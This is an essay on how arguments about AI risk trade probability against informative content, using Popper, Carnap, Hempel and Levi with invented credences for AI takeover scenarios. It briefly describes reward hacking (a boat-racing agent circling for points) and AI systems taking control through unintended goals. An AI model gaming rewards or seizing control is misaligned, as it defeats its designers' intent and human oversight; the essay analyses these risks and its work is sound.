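# The trade-off between cautious and informative claims in arguments about AI risk

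## What arguments about AI risk claim and how they can be cautious

Arguments about AI risk give reasons to think that artificial intelligence could do great and lasting harm to humanity. They vary widely in how much they claim. Some assume only that AI is becoming powerful and that people may fail to control it, and conclude that disaster is a serious possibility. Others specify which kind of system causes the disaster, by what means and in what year. Opinions about the size of the risk also vary widely. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the main arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini report that a few theorists treat human extinction as the default outcome of advanced AI, others think catastrophe is unlikely but the risk is worth reducing, and others doubt that the risk is even that large.

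An argument that assumes less has fewer ways of being wrong, but it seems to leave readers believing that something may go terribly wrong without knowing what to prevent. The question is whether an argument can gain credibility by assuming less without becoming a worse guide to action. Sam Clarke's contrast between general and specific arguments in *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance* is one version of this question. Answering it requires some vocabulary, two rules of probability, and a closer look at the word "cautious", which people apply to arguments for at least five different reasons.

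### Basic terms

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs United States federal agencies to use the word in place of "artificial intelligence" (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*), though Giella reports that some still use "AI". Arguments about AI risk still use the word in its older, narrower sense.

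An AI system is misaligned when it has goals that its makers or users did not intend. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can happen under reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system after each attempt according to a reward signal. First, designers may reward the wrong thing. One system was meant to win a boat-racing video game but was rewarded for in-game points, so it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning. Second, designers may reward the right thing in too narrow a range of situations. A system that had learned to gather shields in a virtual world with monsters kept gathering them in worlds without monsters, where shields were useless.

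An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. One of the largest surveys of AI researchers, quoted by Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used the wording "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, distinguish extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of private freedom. They count all but the last as existential, and they note that doom is less probable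 when it is defined more strictly.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Claim A entails claim B if A cannot be true while B is false, and A is stronger than B if A entails B but B does not entail A. An argument has premises, which its author asks the reader to grant, and a conclusion, which is supposed to follow from them. The argument is valid if the premises together entail the conclusion.

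### A ladder of five claims

Consider five claims, each of which includes the one before. The credences are invented for illustration and are nobody's forecast.

| Step | Claim | Credence | Credence if the step before is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People build very powerful AI by 2050. | 0.8 | – |
| 2 | They do, and an existential catastrophe follows. | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | All this happens, and the catastrophe is that AI systems take control from people. | 0.1 | 0.5 |
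| 4 | All this happens, and the systems do so because training gave them unintended goals. | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 5 | All this happens through a dated series of events that begins at one company. | 0.001 | about 0.014 |

The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), defines loss of control as general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such situations vary in severity and need not end in extinction or catastrophe. Step 3 includes step 2, so it is a stronger claim than just predicting that people will lose control.

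The more possibilities a claim rules out, the more content it has. Step 1 rules out only the futures in which nobody builds such AI by 2050. Step 2 also rules out every future in which humanity builds it and copes. Step 3 rules out catastrophes in which people remain in charge and use AI to destroy one another, and step 4 rules out those in which somebody deliberately gave the systems the goal of seizing power. Step 5 rules out almost everything else. Content therefore rises down the table as credence falls. Karl Popper put this inverse relation at the centre of his philosophy of science.

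More informative claims seem to be more useful. A claim is action-guiding if accepting it makes one available option better than the others. A government that accepts only step 2 has reason to worry, but it does not know whether to spend money on arms control or on better training methods. Step 4 favours training methods. A government that accepted step 5 would know which company to visit and when, but there is no good reason to believe step 5.

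### The rules for "and" and "or"

The order of the credences in the table is not a matter of opinion. "A and B" is never more probable than A. The proof takes two of the basic axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) sets out: no probability is negative, and if two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Now A can be true together with B or without B, and never both, so

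P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

The last term is at least zero, so P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). Someone with a credence of 0.1 in step 3 and 0.15 in step 4 has made a mistake, whatever the facts about AI. How far the credence drops at each step depends on how probable the added detail is if the earlier step is true. The last column gives this probability, which the rule does not determine. Adding unintended goals lowers the credence only a little, since they are a likely explanation of a takeover by AI. Adding a particular company and a particular set of dates lowers it by a factor of seventy.

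The rule for "or" runs the other way: "A or B" is never less probable than A. By the same reasoning,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A).

Step 2 of the ladder has 0.1 more credence than step 3, and the difference covers catastrophes in which AI systems do not take control. Suppose that 0.06 of it is for catastrophes in which people turn AI against one another. Adding this to the 0.1 for step 3 gives a credence of 0.16 to the claim that there is a catastrophe in which either AI systems take control or people turn AI against one another, which is more than either possibility has alone.

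*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* applies both rules to disasters. If a disaster requires several conditions together, it is no more probable than the least probable of them. If any one condition is enough, the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable one. Real disasters can mix the two patterns, for instance when either two conditions together or a third alone would be enough.

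Both rules compare a claim with one of its own parts, so they can't be used to rank unrelated claims by length. For example, "The sun will rise tomorrow, and the day after, and the day after that" has three parts but is far more probable than "this coin will land heads".

### Five things "cautious" can mean

People may call an argument "cautious" because it has few premises, its premises are weak, its conclusion is weak, its author hedges the conclusion with a probability, or its author thinks the risk is low. An argument can have any one of these properties without the others.

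The number of premises in an argument affects how uncertain its conclusion can be, but so does the uncertainty of each premise. If the uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus its probability, then according to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is never greater than the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. With three premises that each have an uncertainty of 1/11, the maximum is 3/11, and a fourth such premise raises it to 4/11. Five weak premises that each have a probability of 0.98 guarantee their conclusion a probability of at least 0.9. By contrast, a valid argument from step 4 of the ladder to step 2 has only one premise, but that premise has a credence of 0.07, so the argument guarantees its conclusion a probability of only 0.07.

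Counting premises is also unreliable because an author can join any number of them with "and" and call the result one. The argument that Cappelen and colleagues examine has just two: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Both are strong, and the paper shows that each depends on two conditions. The first fails if scientific barriers stop progress or if humanity bans the research. The second fails if the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity or if people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

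A conclusion can be less doubtful than a premise that supports it. Step 2 has a credence of 0.2 even though step 4 has only 0.07, because catastrophe could come about in other ways. A reader who rejects step 4 may still have other reasons to believe step 2.

Weakening a premise means replacing it with something it entails, and the result can be longer than the original. An author might begin with the premise that AI systems will be able to gain power over people because they will far exceed people in intelligence. Bales and colleagues require only that the systems are very good at tasks useful for gaining power, or that cheap copying makes capable systems so numerous that together they wield great power, or that people hand power over voluntarily. Because its three parts are joined by "or", this premise is at least as probable as any one of them. Flint goes further in *AI Risk for Epistemic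 Minimalists*, which argues for concern without assuming that AI systems have goals or that their abilities will rise quickly.

A weaker conclusion is one with less content, such as step 2 instead of step 5. An argument can have a weaker conclusion without having weaker premises. For example, Carlsmith argues about existential catastrophe by 2070, but he notes that his main arguments do not depend on any particular period. Dropping the date would weaken the conclusion, since the undated claim must be true if the dated one is, but the premises about why AI systems would seek power could stay the same.

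Hedging a claim keeps all its detail and attaches a probability to it. Chappell (2026), in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, holds that there is at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precaution. In the discussion below the essay, he rightly insists that "this will happen" and "there is a credible chance of this" are very different claims. Writers can hedge a claim of any strength. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe ways AI could kill all or almost all humans, and present them as possibilities that people can work to avoid. Giving a single figure makes a stronger claim than hedging. Carlsmith put the risk at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year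 later, and both estimates imply a risk of at least 1% but can't be inferred from it.

Hedging a claim does not make it safe either. Anyone who holds the credences on the ladder must reject "there is at least a 1% chance of step 5", because their credence in step 5 is only 0.001. The same person accepts step 1 without a hedge, with a credence of 0.8. Hedged claims are also hard to prove wrong. One of Chappell's commenters objects that if ten years passed without superintelligence, a person who had given it a 2% chance could still maintain that the figure was right.

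An argument with a cautious conclusion can still have a very bold premise. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* is meant to assume as little as possible, and it concludes only that AI might bring about change badly at odds with human flourishing. But its first premise is that AI is likely to change life on Earth more, in a short time, than anything since the dawn of the human species. Many readers will doubt this premise and still accept the conclusion, because it takes little support to show that something is possible. The premise would be worth including in an argument for a stronger conclusion.

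A low estimate of AI risk can be a very strong claim about the size of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand may sound like the most cautious person in the debate, and they are cautious in the sense that they will not raise a false alarm. But "at most one in ten thousand" leaves open only a ten-thousandth of the scale from 0 to 1, while "at least 1%" leaves open 99% of it.

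Cappelen and colleagues show how much confidence a very low estimate of the risk requires. They treat the four ways in which their premises could fail as four layers of protection, so that humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. The chance of destruction is the product of the four layers' chances of failure, each given that the earlier layers have failed. To arrive at one in ten thousand, a person who trusts all four layers equally must give each a 90% chance of working, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. Even odds at each layer give 6.25%. They conclude that ruling out any significant risk takes unreasonable confidence. The structure does favour the optimist to some extent, because humanity survives if any one layer works. Even odds at each layer already make survival about 94% likely, and the high confidence is needed to raise that to 99.99%.

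A sceptic can argue without starting from layers. One commenter on Chappell's essay starts from the many decades in which superintelligence could arrive, gives each a chance far below 1%, and finds little evidence for a higher figure in the near future. Chappell replies that a decade of rapid progress that surprises almost everyone is not typical. The commenter then concedes that the dispute depends entirely on whether present technology is relevant to superintelligence, and judges that it is not. The low estimate is therefore only as secure as that judgement, which is a substantial premise about AI and may be right or wrong.

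Confident dismissals often rest on unstated premises of this kind. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who rejects the idea that AI might destroy humanity. The reconstruction lists nine steps before the conclusion, six of them implicit. They include the premises that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, that the destruction of humanity by AI is an extraordinary claim, and that arguments for it are unfalsifiable and contradict themselves. The conclusion is that these arguments are unfounded speculation. Even if every step is correct, the danger could still be large, because a bad argument for a danger is not evidence that the danger is small. To reach a low estimate, Andreessen also needs to assume that the catastrophe is very improbable before hearing any arguments for it. Calling the claim extraordinary already assumes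 this, in a premise that the reconstruction marks as implicit.

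## Why a claim that says more is less probable

On the ladder each step visibly contains the one before. The same rule covers any two claims of which one entails the other, even if they share no wording. "An AI system will kill every human being by 2040" entails "some technology will cause human extinction this century". Call the stronger claim H and the weaker one E. Since H cannot be true without E, "H and E" is true in exactly the circumstances in which H is true, so the two have the same probability. The rule for "and" then gives

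P(H) = P(H and E) = P(E) − P(E and not H),

so P(H) is at most P(E). The gap between them is the probability that the weaker claim is true and the stronger one false. It disappears only if E has no chance of being true without H. Probabilities given some evidence e, written P(H | e), obey the same axioms, so P(H | e) is at most P(E | e) whatever the evidence is.

### Two measures of content

Entailment orders claims by strength but doesn't measure the differences between them. To measure them, *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) starts with a language so small that one can list every state of the world it can describe. In its example, a census records whether each of three inhabitants is male or female and young or old. There are four possibilities for each inhabitant, so 64 complete descriptions in all. The sentence "The first is a young man and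 the second a young woman" is compatible with four of these, and its content is the set of 60 that it excludes.

To turn content into a number, they give each description a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The probability of a claim h before any evidence is the total weight of the descriptions in which h is true. They then offer two measures:

content: cont(h) = 1 − P(h)

information: inf(h) = −log₂ P(h)

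With equal weights, the census sentence has a probability of 4/64, or 1/16, a content of 15/16 and an information value of 4. Each halving of the probability adds 1 to the information value.

The credences on the ladder already reflect the evidence e, so the useful quantity is what each claim h adds to that evidence. The claim adds exactly −log₂ P(h | e) bits of information and an amount of content proportional to 1 − P(h | e).

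| Step | Claim, in brief | Credence | Content | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very powerful AI by 2050 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Existential catastrophe follows | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 3 | AI systems take control | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 4 | Unintended goals are the reason | 0.07 | 0.93 | 3.8 |
| 5 | Dated events at one company | 0.001 | 0.999 | 10.0 |

Both measures rank the steps in the same order, but step 2 adds the most content (0.6, compared with less than 0.07 for step 5), while step 5 adds the most information (about 6.1). How much a detailed scenario adds to a general warning therefore depends on the measure.

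Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept both the content measure and the information measure because their intuitions about adding claims together conflict. Suppose someone learns a series of independent facts, each with a probability of one half. On the content measure, the first adds 1/2, the next 1/4 and the next 1/8, which seems too little for the later ones. On the information measure, each adds 1, but two claims can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. With 64 equally weighted possibilities, two claims that each leave 32 open have an information value of 1 each. If they have only one possibility in common, their conjunction has a value of 6.

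If content is defined as 1 − P(h), a claim with more content is less probable by definition, even when the two claims are unrelated. When one claim entails another, the stronger claim rules out every possibility that the weaker one does, so it cannot be more probable, however the possibilities are weighted. This second result does not depend on how content is defined.

### Popper's case against aiming at high probability

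Badino, in *An application of information theory to the problem of the scientific experiment*, traces Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory to Popper's idea that the less probable a sentence is, the more information it carries. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959, first published in German in 1934), Popper used this idea to attack the view that scientists look for highly probable theories. Scientists want theories that rule out a great deal, because such theories explain more and can be tested in more ways, but ruling out more also makes a theory less probable. Anyone who valued probability above all would do best to assert only tautologies such as "it will rain tomorrow or it will not", which have a probability of 1. Scientists don't do this, so high probability cannot be their main aim. They look instead for theories with, in Popper's words, "a high informative content, well backed by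 experience".

He gives the example of fortune-tellers, whose predictions are so cautious and imprecise that they are almost bound to come true. A warning that AI might someday cause serious trouble is probable for much the same reason. Critics who call AI risk claims unfalsifiable make a related complaint.

Popper also held that a universal law has zero probability in an infinite universe, however much evidence supports it. Einstein's and Newton's theories of gravity would then both have probability zero, so probability could not be used to choose between them. This result depends on how one assigns the initial probabilities, and Popper's main argument does not need it. That argument shows that high probability is not enough to make a theory good. Probability still matters, because when two theories say equally much, there is every reason to prefer the more probable one.

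### Corroboration

Popper proposed judging a theory by its degree of corroboration instead of its probability. Corroboration depends on how severely the theory has been tested and how well it has stood up, so counting favourable observations is not enough. People have seen many black crows and have measured the charge of the electron far less often, yet Popper judged Robert Millikan's value for the charge to be better corroborated than "all crows are black". A precise value can fail in many more ways, so each test it passes is more severe.

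Karl Popper used a die to show that support from evidence cannot be a probability. Before the result of a throw is known, "six" has a probability of 1/6 and "not six" has 5/6. Learning that the number is even raises the probability of "six" to 1/3 and lowers that of "not six" to 2/3. The evidence supports "six" and counts against "not six", although "not six" is still twice as probable.

One version of Popper's measure is

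C(h, e) = [P(e | h) − P(e)] / [P(e | h) − P(h and e) + P(e)].

The value is positive if h makes the evidence e more probable, zero if h makes no difference to it, and −1 if e refutes h. The highest value h can reach is its content, 1 − P(h), so a claim with little content can never score well. For the die, "six" scores 0.375 and "not six" about −0.18. Popper added that the value counts as corroboration only if e reports the results of sincere attempts to refute h, a condition that no formula can express.

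### Carnap's reply

Carnap translated Popper's German term for degree of corroboration as "degree of confirmation" and used the phrase for P(h | e), the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. Popper accused him of contradicting himself, because Carnap also counted evidence as confirming a hypothesis whenever it raised the hypothesis's probability. Learning that a die landed on an even number therefore confirms "six" and does not confirm "not six", yet "six" has the lower degree of confirmation. This is like saying that one room is warm and another is not, but the second is warmer. By Popper's account, Bar-Hillel answered that the criticism was purely verbal and that Carnap had anticipated it.

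Carnap (1962), in *Preface to 2nd edition of The Logical Foundation of Probability*, later separated two senses of "confirmation". It can mean how firm a hypothesis is given the evidence, P(h | e), or how much firmer the evidence has made it, which can be measured as P(h | e) − P(h). The contradiction disappears once these senses are separated. Carnap had good reason to care about the first. He understood probabilities as fair betting quotients, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, and a person offered even odds on the die after hearing that the number is even should still bet on "not six". But his distinction doesn't undermine Popper's main observation that evidence can raise the probability of one claim more than that of another and still leave the first claim less probable.

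Whether evidence raises the probability of a claim also depends on the starting probability. If a reader's credence already reflects the evidence, hearing it again does not raise that credence. For example, an expert who has known for years about the boat-racing system that learned to circle for points will not become more confident that training produces unintended goals when someone mentions it again. The example can still support that claim if one measures the increase from a probability that does not yet take the example into account.

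The ladder shows how the two senses differ for AI risk. Suppose researchers try hard to show that a new training method gives AI systems only the goals the researchers intend, and the method keeps failing. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that this result has a probability of 0.5 if step 4 is true and 0.1 if it is not.

| Step | Credence before | Credence after | Popper's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
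| 1 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.59 |

The order of the credences has to stay the same after the experiments, and it does. But the credence in step 4 rises more than the credence in step 2, both in absolute terms and in proportion. It almost quadruples, while the credence in step 2 almost doubles. Step 4 gains more because it is about training, which the experiments tested. Much of the credence in step 2 comes from other kinds of catastrophe, and the experiments are not evidence about those.

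### Contradictions, additions and bad theories

A contradiction has a probability of 0, so it has the maximum content, 1, and infinite information. Philosophers call this the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accept the result, since information in their sense need not be true, and remark that a self-contradictory sentence is "too informative to be true". The result also fits the ordering of claims by strength, because a contradiction entails every claim. High content is therefore not a merit by itself. A writer who claims that two incompatible AI scenarios will both happen rules out every possible future. If the writer claimed instead that one or the other will happen, the claim would have much less content but could be true.

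It is harder to deal with an irrelevant claim that someone adds to a good theory. *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration* (Sprenger 2015) gives the example of the wave theory of light, which (with some auxiliary assumptions) entails the interference pattern that Thomas Young saw when light passed through two slits. If someone adds the claim that the chicken came before the egg, the longer theory still entails the pattern, so the observation multiplies the probability of both theories by the same factor, 1/P(e). Measured by proportional increase, the experiment therefore supports the longer theory as much as the original, even though the added claim has nothing to do with light.

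Step 5 of the ladder has the same defect. The experiments on training have nothing to do with its dates or its company, yet its credence rises by the same factor as that of step 4. Popper wanted a measure that gives the longer claim less credit, but his gives step 5 only slightly less than step 4, 0.59 against 0.63. The credence of step 5 is 0.004, though a reader who saw only the 0.59 might think that the experiments had made the dated scenario believable. If step 4 is true, the chance that the details in step 5 are right is still one in seventy.

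Some improbable theories are simply bad. If step 5 had the same dated events begin at a bakery instead of an AI company, it would be just as detailed, and neither version would entail the other. But the bakery version would be far less probable, so it would score higher on both measures in the first table. Its extra improbability comes from what everyone knows about bakeries. Popper's own definition of content is meant to avoid this problem by using the probability a claim has before any evidence.

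But those initial probabilities are hard to determine. Popper himself argued that logic alone cannot supply them for measurable quantities such as length, because changing the scale of measurement would change which lengths count as equally probable. Carnap and Bar-Hillel found that even in their small languages, the obvious choice of giving all descriptions equal weight means that past cases provide no evidence about future ones. People can therefore reasonably dispute the weights used to compare the content of unrelated claims, but comparing a claim with something it entails doesn't require choosing weights.

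### Sprenger's impossibility results

Popper hoped his measure would give a theory a higher score both for predicting the evidence and for saying a lot. Carl Hempel and Isaac Levi, who proposed rules for accepting hypotheses in the 1960s, also wanted to give weight to both. But Sprenger shows that if two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, Popper's measure always gives the higher score to the one that was more probable to begin with, except in the uninteresting case where the evidence proves the hypothesis. For example, steps 4 and 5 both give the experimental result a probability of 0.5, and the step with more content gets the lower score. Step 4 scores higher than step 2 only because it predicts the result better. Extra content can raise a hypothesis's score on this measure only by helping to predict the evidence, and otherwise it lowers the score.

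Small changes to the measure will not help. Sprenger proves that if a measure depends only on P(e | h), P(e) and P(h), and satisfies a weak principle about prediction, then the less probable of two hypotheses always scores lower when both predict the evidence equally well and better than chance. The principle applies to two hypotheses that cannot both be true. It says that the evidence must favour the first if the first predicts it at least as well as the second, and the denial of the first predicts it no better than the denial of the second, with a real difference in at least one of these comparisons.

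A numerical example shows why the two demands conflict. Suppose hypothesis A has a probability of 0.3, B has a probability of 0.1, and the remaining alternatives have a combined probability of 0.6. The evidence has a probability of 0.8 under either A or B, and 0.2 under the alternatives. If A is false, the probability of the evidence is about 0.29, because B is the only good predictor left. If B is false, it is 0.4. The denial of A therefore predicts the evidence less well than the denial of B, so the principle favours A, the more probable hypothesis. The same result holds whenever two competing hypotheses predict the evidence equally well and better than the alternatives do.

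A second theorem reaches a similar result without that principle. It assumes that completely irrelevant evidence doesn't change a theory's score, and that adding an irrelevant claim to a theory that entails the evidence never raises its score. If two theories predict the evidence equally well, a measure that meets both conditions never gives the less probable one a higher score.

Sprenger suspects that the problem comes from comparing a hypothesis with all its alternatives lumped together, so he does not give up on corroboration. Suppose a coin lands heads in 53% of a long series of tosses. How well this result fits the hypothesis that the coin lands heads 99% of the time should not affect how well it corroborates the hypothesis that the coin is fair. He suggests comparing a hypothesis with its best-performing rival instead, but leaves the details to later work. Until someone supplies them,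 it is safer to report credence and content separately than to combine them in one score. The theorems don't rule out separate reporting, since they concern only attempts to measure both with a single number.

### Where the inverse relation stops

The trade-off between saying more and being probable is unavoidable only when one claim entails the other, so it does not apply to unrelated claims such as the ones about three sunrises and a coin. Even when it does apply, adding a detail that is practically certain given the rest of the claim barely lowers the claim's probability.

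The evidence must also stay the same. After the failed experiments, step 4 has a credence of 0.27, which is higher than the 0.2 that step 2 had before them. A specific claim can become more credible than a general one used to be, although here the general one has risen to 0.375 and remains more credible. Carnap and Bar-Hillel attach the same condition to their content measure. A less probable claim always adds more content if the evidence is fixed, but not necessarily if the evidence differs, because the content that a claim h adds to evidence e is P(e) × (1 − P(h | e)). A claim with a probability of 0.5 on evidence that had a probability of 0.5 adds 0.25, while a claim with a probability of 0.2 on evidence that had a probability of 0.1 adds 0.08.

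Two people who have seen different evidence, or who weigh it differently, are like one person at two different times. Someone who knows the research on training well may give step 4 a credence of 0.3 while a colleague gives step 2 only 0.2. Neither has broken a rule of probability, and the colleague cannot rebut the 0.3 by pointing out that step 4 is the more informative claim.

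## How much error is worth risking for information

A reader who knows the credence and content of each claim still needs a way to decide which ones to accept, that is, to treat as true in further reasoning. In his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*, the philosopher William James observed that people who form opinions aim both to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false. These aims can conflict, because a person who believes nothing avoids all errors but has no true beliefs either.

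Levi (2005) explains in *Degrees of Belief* that seeking only to avoid error, or only to gain information, leads to an absurd policy. Someone with only the first aim would keep to claims that rule nothing out, like Popper's tautologies, while someone with only the second would accept a contradiction. Even if contradictions were forbidden, the second person would have to accept the most informative consistent answer, however improbable. If two answers tied, they could not suspend judgement, because "one or the other" is less informative than either.

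A sensible person therefore risks some error to gain some information. The difficulty is to say how much.

### Scoring claims by content

Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, treated acceptance as a decision with a score. If a scientist accepts a true claim, the score is the amount of content that the claim adds to what scientists already accept. If the claim is false, the scientist loses the same amount. Leaving the matter open scores zero. For a claim with probability p that would add content m, the expected score of accepting it is

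p × m − (1 − p) × m = m × (2p − 1).

The expected gain is positive whenever p is above 1/2, so the rule is to accept any claim that is more likely true than false. Although the scoring was meant to reward informative claims, a claim's content affects only the size of the expected gain, not whether the claim is accepted. Hempel himself judged the rule far too liberal for pure science.

Nineteen years later, Hempel (1981) added in *Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction* that the rule leads to the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg devised. Olsson (2006), in *Levi and the Lottery*, describes a lottery with a million tickets, exactly one of which will win. Each ticket is almost certain to lose, so a person who accepts highly probable claims must accept of each ticket that it will lose. Together, these claims entail that no ticket will win, which the person knows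 to be false.

The same thing happens with far fewer possibilities. In another example with invented credences, a forecaster is sure that exactly one of five futures will come about.

| Future | Credence that it happens | Credence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Shared benefits: people control powerful AI and most of them gain from it | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Rule by a few: people control powerful AI and a small group uses it to rule the rest | 0.25 | 0.75 |
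| Stalled progress: AI never becomes powerful enough to change who rules | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Gradual takeover: AI systems take control over decades | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Sudden takeover: AI systems take control within weeks | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Every figure in the last column is above 1/2, so a forecaster who followed the 1962 rule would accept that none of the five futures will happen, while still being sure that one of them will.

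Raising the threshold to 0.82 creates a different problem. The forecaster now accepts that there will be no gradual takeover and that there will be no sudden one. But they may not accept that there will be neither, because that claim has a credence of only 0.80, even though it follows from the two claims they do accept. Kyburg tolerated this. He let people accept each claim about a lottery ticket as long as they did not combine the claims. Olsson replies that such a person is certain to be wrong about something, and that nobody could have a good reason to enter that state deliberately.

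### Choosing a degree of boldness

Levi first set out a better rule in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). An inquirer begins with a question and divides the possibilities into cells, exactly one of which must be true. An answer keeps some cells and rejects the others, so the inquirer can suspend judgement between two or three cells without suspending it between all of them. According to Olsson's *Potential Answers* (2006), earlier theories let the inquirer choose only one cell or none.

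Each cell has a credence P and an information weight M, and the weights add up to 1. The weight measures how much the inquirer would gain in information by rejecting the cell. The content of an answer h is therefore 1 − M(h), where M(h) is the total weight of the cells it keeps. If truth counts for a fraction α of the value of an answer and content for the rest, the expected value of accepting h is

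α × P(h) + (1 − α) × (1 − M(h)).

Dividing by α and dropping a constant does not change which answer comes out best, and it leaves

P(h) − q × M(h), where q = (1 − α)/α.

The number q measures the inquirer's boldness. Levi requires α to be at least 1/2, so that no false answer, however informative, is worth more than a true one. This keeps q between 0 and 1. When q is 0, the inquirer is a sceptic who accepts nothing beyond what they already know.

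Credences (P) and weights (M) both add across cells, so the value of an answer is the sum of P − qM over the cells it keeps. Keeping a cell with a negative value lowers this sum, so the best policy is to reject a cell when P is less than qM and keep it otherwise.

If the forecaster gives each of the five futures a weight of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Boldness q | q × M | Futures rejected | Credence in the accepted answer |
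|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | Gradual takeover, sudden takeover | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | Sudden takeover | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | None | 1 |

Stalled progress remains at boldness 1 because its credence is exactly 0.20, not below it. Adding up the values confirms the middle row. At boldness 0.5, keeping the first four futures scores 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55, while keeping either the first three or all five scores 0.50.

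Even the boldest forecaster cannot accept "shared benefits" alone here, although it is the most probable future, because rule by a few has a credence above 0.20. But this forecaster does reject both kinds of takeover, which together have a credence of 0.20. That gives up a lot for a narrower answer, because acceptance in Levi's theory is full belief, so the forecaster no longer counts an AI takeover as a serious possibility.

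The weights matter as much as the boldness. If they equalled the credences, as in the content measure 1 − P(h), the inquirer would never reject anything, because P is never less than q × P when q is at most 1. Levi lets the weights reflect whatever the inquirer values in an answer, such as simplicity, explanatory power or even agreement with a political agenda. Equal weights aren't neutral, because they depend on how the inquirer divides the possibilities. Suppose the forecaster splits shared benefits into five versions with a credence of 0.07 each, and gives all nine cells the same weight, about 0.11. At boldness 1 they reject every version of the most probable future and keep gradual takeover. Giving the five versions a weight of 0.04 each would prevent this, but then the forecaster has to defend unequal weights.

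The choice of question has a similar effect. If the forecaster is asked only "Will AI systems take control, yes or no?", there are two cells, each with a weight of 0.5. The forecaster gives "yes" a credence of 0.20, so they reject it at any boldness above 0.4. With the five-way question, they reject both kinds of takeover only above 0.75. Two people with the same credences and a boldness of 0.5 could therefore disagree about whether to dismiss an AI takeover because they started from different questions.

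Levi also uses this dependence on the question to avoid the lottery paradox. For the question "Which ticket will win?", each ticket's credence equals its weight, so the inquirer rejects none. For the question "Will ticket 1 win?", the inquirer may well accept that it will lose. But they cannot combine answers to separate questions all at once. If they accept the answers one at a time, each rejected ticket makes the remaining ones more likely to win. In Olsson's example, an inquirer who requires a probability of 0.99 has to stop with 99 tickets left, because the next one would lose with a probability of only 98/99.

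None of this determines what q should be. Limiting it to between 0 and 1 excludes only inquirers who would prefer an informative falsehood to an uninformative truth. A precise value is often unnecessary, since the forecaster with the five-way question gets the same answer at any boldness from just above 0.25 up to 0.75. But near a boundary, a small difference in boldness can change the answer. Olsson imagines someone predicting the colour of a liquid, with credences of 0.9 for red, 0.09 for white and 0.01 for blue, and equal weights. At boldness 0.3 they accept "red", and at 0.2 only "red or white". To be consistent, a person who is bold about reassuring claims and timid about alarming ones, or the reverse, also needs a reason for the difference. But a person can be consistent at any level of boldness, so the reason for choosing one has to come from how the answer will be used.

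### What people want from an estimate

Psychologists have measured how much error listeners will accept for a more informative answer. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants were told the correct answer, 159, and then compared the estimates "140–150" and "50–300". About 90% preferred the first, although only the second contains 159.

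The researchers explained this by measuring error relative to claimed precision. They divided the distance between the truth and the interval's midpoint by the interval's width. An estimate of 120–140 members is off by about 1.5 times its width. An estimate of 130–132 is off by 14 times its width, so it looks much worse, even though its midpoint is slightly closer to the truth.

In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) asked three groups of 43 or 44 people to estimate the answers to 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, choosing among scales of different coarseness, such as centuries, decades or single years. The second gave intervals they were 95% confident contained the answer. The third gave a best guess and a likely error on either side. The groups' intervals contained the truth 55%,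 43% and 45% of the time, respectively.

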